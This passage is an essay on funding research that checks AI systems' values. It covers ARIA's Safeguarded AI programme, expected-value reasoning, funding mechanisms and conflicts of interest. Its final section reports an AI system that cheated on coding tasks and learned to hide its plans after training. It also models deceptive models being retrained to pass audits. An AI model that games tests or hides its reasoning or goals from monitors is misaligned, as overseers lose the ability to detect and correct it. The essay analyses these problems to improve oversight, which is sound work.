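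ARIA made a second change in early 2026. According to the *Safeguarded AI* programme page, it dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. ARIA had originally assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but it now considered that assumption false.

Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that the £18 million went to expand the programme's tools for mathematical modelling and proof, so that large numbers of AI agents can write software along with proofs that it is correct. She also considered international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and put more emphasis on making society resilient.

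A call for cybersecurity projects that opened in September shows how closely ARIA intends to steer this work. Teams build in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them.

Most of this work doesn't directly concern an AI system's values. A proof that a firewall is secure holds regardless of the values of the model that wrote it, but there is no such proof for the stroke assistant's conversations. The programme still depends somewhat on alignment, since Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

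ARIA's new plan keeps two kinds of work that could help. It funds tools that help people state what they want and find hidden assumptions, because mistakes will increasingly be in the specifications as proofs become easier to produce. It also supports research on eliciting and aggregating preferences, which means finding out what risks different groups would accept and combining their answers.

One possible approach is to use a bargaining formula. Suppose patients and doctors have to choose between two rules for when the assistant mentions bleeding. Compared with having no agreed rule, the first is worth 8 to the patients and 1 to the doctors, and the second is worth 4 to each. Adding the benefits favours the first rule, 9 to 8, but multiplying them, as the standard Nash bargaining solution does, favours the second, 16 to 8. Choosing a formula is a moral decision, so the groups would need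 to agree on that too.

This work is validation rather than verification. The change of course probably did little to set back the verification of values, because the cancelled award was for building capabilities, not measuring values. The main loss may be the planned demonstrations in areas such as clinical trials, which were closer to medical advice than a firewall is.

Events are also pushing public money towards cybersecurity. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Two days later, the British government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million. Some of it may pay for tests of models' values, since the institute examines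 leading models before release. But funding that follows incidents will tend to be late in reaching problems such as misled patients, which don't cause an emergency that everyone can see.

### Counting what would happen anyway

Dalrymple's reasoning can be written as a calculation in which a funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. Project A has a 40% chance of producing something worth 10, so its expected value is 4. Project B has a 10% chance of producing something worth 20, so its expected value is 2, which makes A look twice as good.

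Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a company would do A anyway, but only a 10% chance that anyone else would do B. The funder makes a difference only when nobody else would have done the work, so A's value falls from 4 to 0.8 (4 × 0.2) and B's from 2 to 1.8 (2 × 0.9). This makes B more than twice as good as A.

Companies want some research for their own products, such as tools for finding software bugs. But no company has much reason to pay for a study of how often audits wrongly clear a deceptive model, because the results could embarrass the company and would help its competitors.

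The new ranking depends on guesses that nobody can make precisely. If the chance of a company doing A were 50% instead of 80%, A would be worth 2 and would win. The two projects tie at 55%. Few funders can reliably tell a 10% chance of success from a 4% one, but if B's chance were 4%, it would be worth only 0.72 and would lose.

The calculation also leaves out the value of doing A sooner. A company might take three years to get round to it. If A would be useful for ten years, the funder's money would still secure 30% of its value in the cases where the company would eventually have done it anyway. A would then be worth 1.76 (4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3)) and B, with the same correction, 1.86, which makes the projects almost equal.

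A company might also do the work and keep the results to itself. A hospital, for example, can't use an unpublished error rate to judge a certificate. Funders should therefore estimate the chance that someone else would both do the work and publish it. That chance is probably much lower for audits than for work on general capabilities.

Despite these problems, the calculation is worth doing because it shows which guess matters most. In this case, asking a few companies about their plans for A could be more useful than another expert review of its scientific merit. If the ranking still changes with every plausible guess, the funder could split the money between the projects or pay for a small first stage of each.

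### Who carries the risk of failure

Funders also have to choose how to pay. The main options differ in who loses money when the work fails and in what they encourage people to do.

| Method | Who bears the cost of failure | What it rewards | Main danger when checking values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Funder | A convincing proposal and a good record | Researchers publish a new test but don't measure how often it fails |
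| Milestone contract | Funder until a target is missed, then the contractor | Meeting targets on time | The targets are easier than the real aim |
| Prize | Entrants | The best result under the contest's rules | The winning method works only in the contest |
| Advance purchase commitment | The firm developing the product | A product that meets the buyer's specification | The buyer specifies the wrong thing |
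| Industry levy | The companies that pay it | Nothing, until someone decides how to spend it | Companies influence the spending |
| Mandatory audit | The audited company pays, but users suffer from a false pass | Meeting the legal duty cheaply | Auditors compete to be lenient |

Grants suit questions whose answers nobody can specify in advance, such as how to define deception. The researcher gets paid even if the idea fails, which makes it easier to try risky ideas but also to carry on with ones that aren't working.

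Milestones limit the money wasted on projects that fail. Suppose every project costs £1 million and has a 10% chance of success. A funder with £10 million could pay for ten projects and expect one success. Or it could give each project £100,000 and pay the other £900,000 only if the early results were good. If the early results exposed half of the failures without ruling out any successes, a project would cost £595,000 on average. The same £10 million would then pay for about 17 projects, with an expected 1.7 successes.

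But early results can mislead. If the funder also dropped half of the projects that would have succeeded, it could expect only 0.9 successes, fewer than if it had paid for ten projects in full. Milestones work best when early progress reliably predicts the final result. They also need targets that measure the right thing, which are hard to set even in a programme as structured as ASIMOV.

A prize requires an exact definition of success. For example, a funder could offer £1 million for an auditing method that finds 80% of planted goals and wrongly flags fewer than 2% of harmless models. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 2%, the organisers would have to test the method on about 150 harmless models (3/0.02), even if it flagged none of them. They would have to pay for those models whether or not anyone won. If ten equally good teams entered, each would win £100,000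 on average, but nine would get nothing. Small university groups may not be able to take that risk.

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. A group of hospitals might promise to buy 100 audits at £400,000 each from any firm whose method reached stated error rates. A firm that succeeded would have a guaranteed market, and the hospitals would keep their £40 million if none did. The hospitals would still risk paying for a method that met their specification but didn't detect the deception that patients care about.

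Britain already uses government purchasing to support AI companies. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* describes a £180 million programme that makes the state an early customer and lets companies keep their intellectual property. The first two contracts, announced on 2 December 2026, are for military AI and cheaper computing. A similar programme for audits would need different terms, because outsiders can't check the error rates of a method that its owner keeps secret.

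A levy raises money, but someone still has to decide how to spend it. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would take £20 million a year from a company with sales of £20 billion, not far below the Alignment Project's whole fund. Companies could not withhold the money after an embarrassing result, but they would have a strong interest in who controlled it.

Mandatory audits, such as those Illinois will require, create steady demand for auditors but not necessarily for good audits, because a company that only needs a signature will prefer a cheap, lenient auditor. Requiring auditors to show that they can find flaws deliberately planted in test models would give them a reason to pay for better methods.

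Bengio and colleagues think that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Where existing methods are good enough, an audit requirement may achieve more than another research grant. But the best methods for finding hidden goals still miss many planted examples, so requiring audits for them without further research would mostly produce unreliable audits.

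Funders could sensibly start with grants while researchers are still working out what to measure, then move to prizes or purchase commitments once researchers can state acceptable error rates. Auditing games are probably close to that point, but definitions of deception are not.

### Money from the companies under examination

AI companies have the money, models and engineers that this research needs. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project could pay for at least five grants of the maximum size, according to the UK government's figure. Access to models can matter more than money, because outsiders can't study a model's activations if only its developer can see them.

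When companies fund this research, their choice of convenient questions is a greater danger than false results. A company might fund ten studies of how its AI medical assistant could explain risks more clearly and none of how often it hides them. Even if every study were honest and well designed, together they would give a misleadingly favourable picture of the assistant. Peer reviewers would not notice, because they examine one paper at a time.

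Companies may also have a financial reason to avoid discovering certain things about their models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can benefit from understating what its model can do if that helps it meet regulatory standards. They see this as a structural reason why leading companies may invest too little in detecting hidden abilities. The same probably applies to hidden goals, since a developer that finds one may have to delay a profitable product.

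Several safeguards would help:

- People outside the company choose the projects, and publish the list of questions they rejected.
- The company pays the full amount in advance, so it can't threaten to stop after a bad result.
- Researchers have a contractual right to publish, with a short delay only for security problems.
- Access to the model lasts for an agreed period, whatever the researchers find.
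- No company provides more than a set share of a fund.

The third and fourth matter most for work on values. A fund can replace a sponsor's money, but only the sponsor can give access to its model. A researcher who hopes to use the sponsor's next model may avoid publishing a harsh result about the current one, even if no one at the company has asked them to hold back.

Public funding is easiest to justify for research that benefits many people but that no company can profit from. If a team discovers that a common audit misses half of all hidden goals, the finding is useful to hospitals, regulators and competing developers, but the team can't charge most of them for it. Evidence that a method doesn't work is especially hard to sell. Governments could also pay for computing and access to AI systems, so that independent researchers don't have to ask a developer for either.

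Governments have conflicts of interest too. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced both the Alignment Project's new funding and the contracts meant to help British AI companies grow. A government that buys AI for its army and promises economic growth from it may not welcome evidence that the technology is untrustworthy. Having several independent funders with different interests would therefore be safer than relying on the state alone.

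### When a better test becomes better training material

Even well-chosen research could backfire, because developers can train models to pass the resulting tests. Song and colleagues describe an AI system that cheated on programming tasks and wrote "let's hack" while planning how. When its developer trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to disguise them instead, which made the cheating harder to detect.

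Suppose there are 100 deceptive models, and a new test catches 80 of them. Their developers retrain those 80 until they pass. The retraining removes the deception in 40 of them and teaches the other 40 to hide it from the test. The number of deceptive models has fallen from 100 to 60, which is an improvement, but all 100 models now pass, including those that are still deceptive. Anyone who relies on the test to certify models is worse off, unless they know about the retraining.

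The problem is much smaller for mathematical proofs. ARIA plans to publish its tools so that AI companies can use them in training. According to ARIA, Dalrymple expects this to make later models better at writing verified software. The proof checker requires the software to be correct in every case, so a model can't pass by learning which cases will be tested. An honest answer in a test of values, however, is only a sample of how the model behaves.

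Bengio and colleagues raise a broader concern about what they call "safetywashing", which is using safety to justify research that does nothing for safety overall. Their example is methods for supervising very capable AI, which developers could use to build systems that humans can't reliably monitor. A funder should therefore ask whether a project would help outsiders check a model more than it would help a developer build a stronger one.

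If funders refused to pay for better tests, developers would still train against the existing ones, and a crude test is usually easier to fool. It would be better to keep some tests secret. Developers could train on a public set, while an independent body tested systems on a private set and never gave developers the individual results. Song and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation materials secure and maintaining them over time, so that developers are less able to game them.

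A secret test gradually becomes less useful as details leak and models change, so someone has to keep writing new tests and checking them against newly planted goals. Researchers get little credit for this maintenance, and a two-year grant for a new method won't cover it. A funder that wants testing to remain useful should budget for replacement tests from the start.
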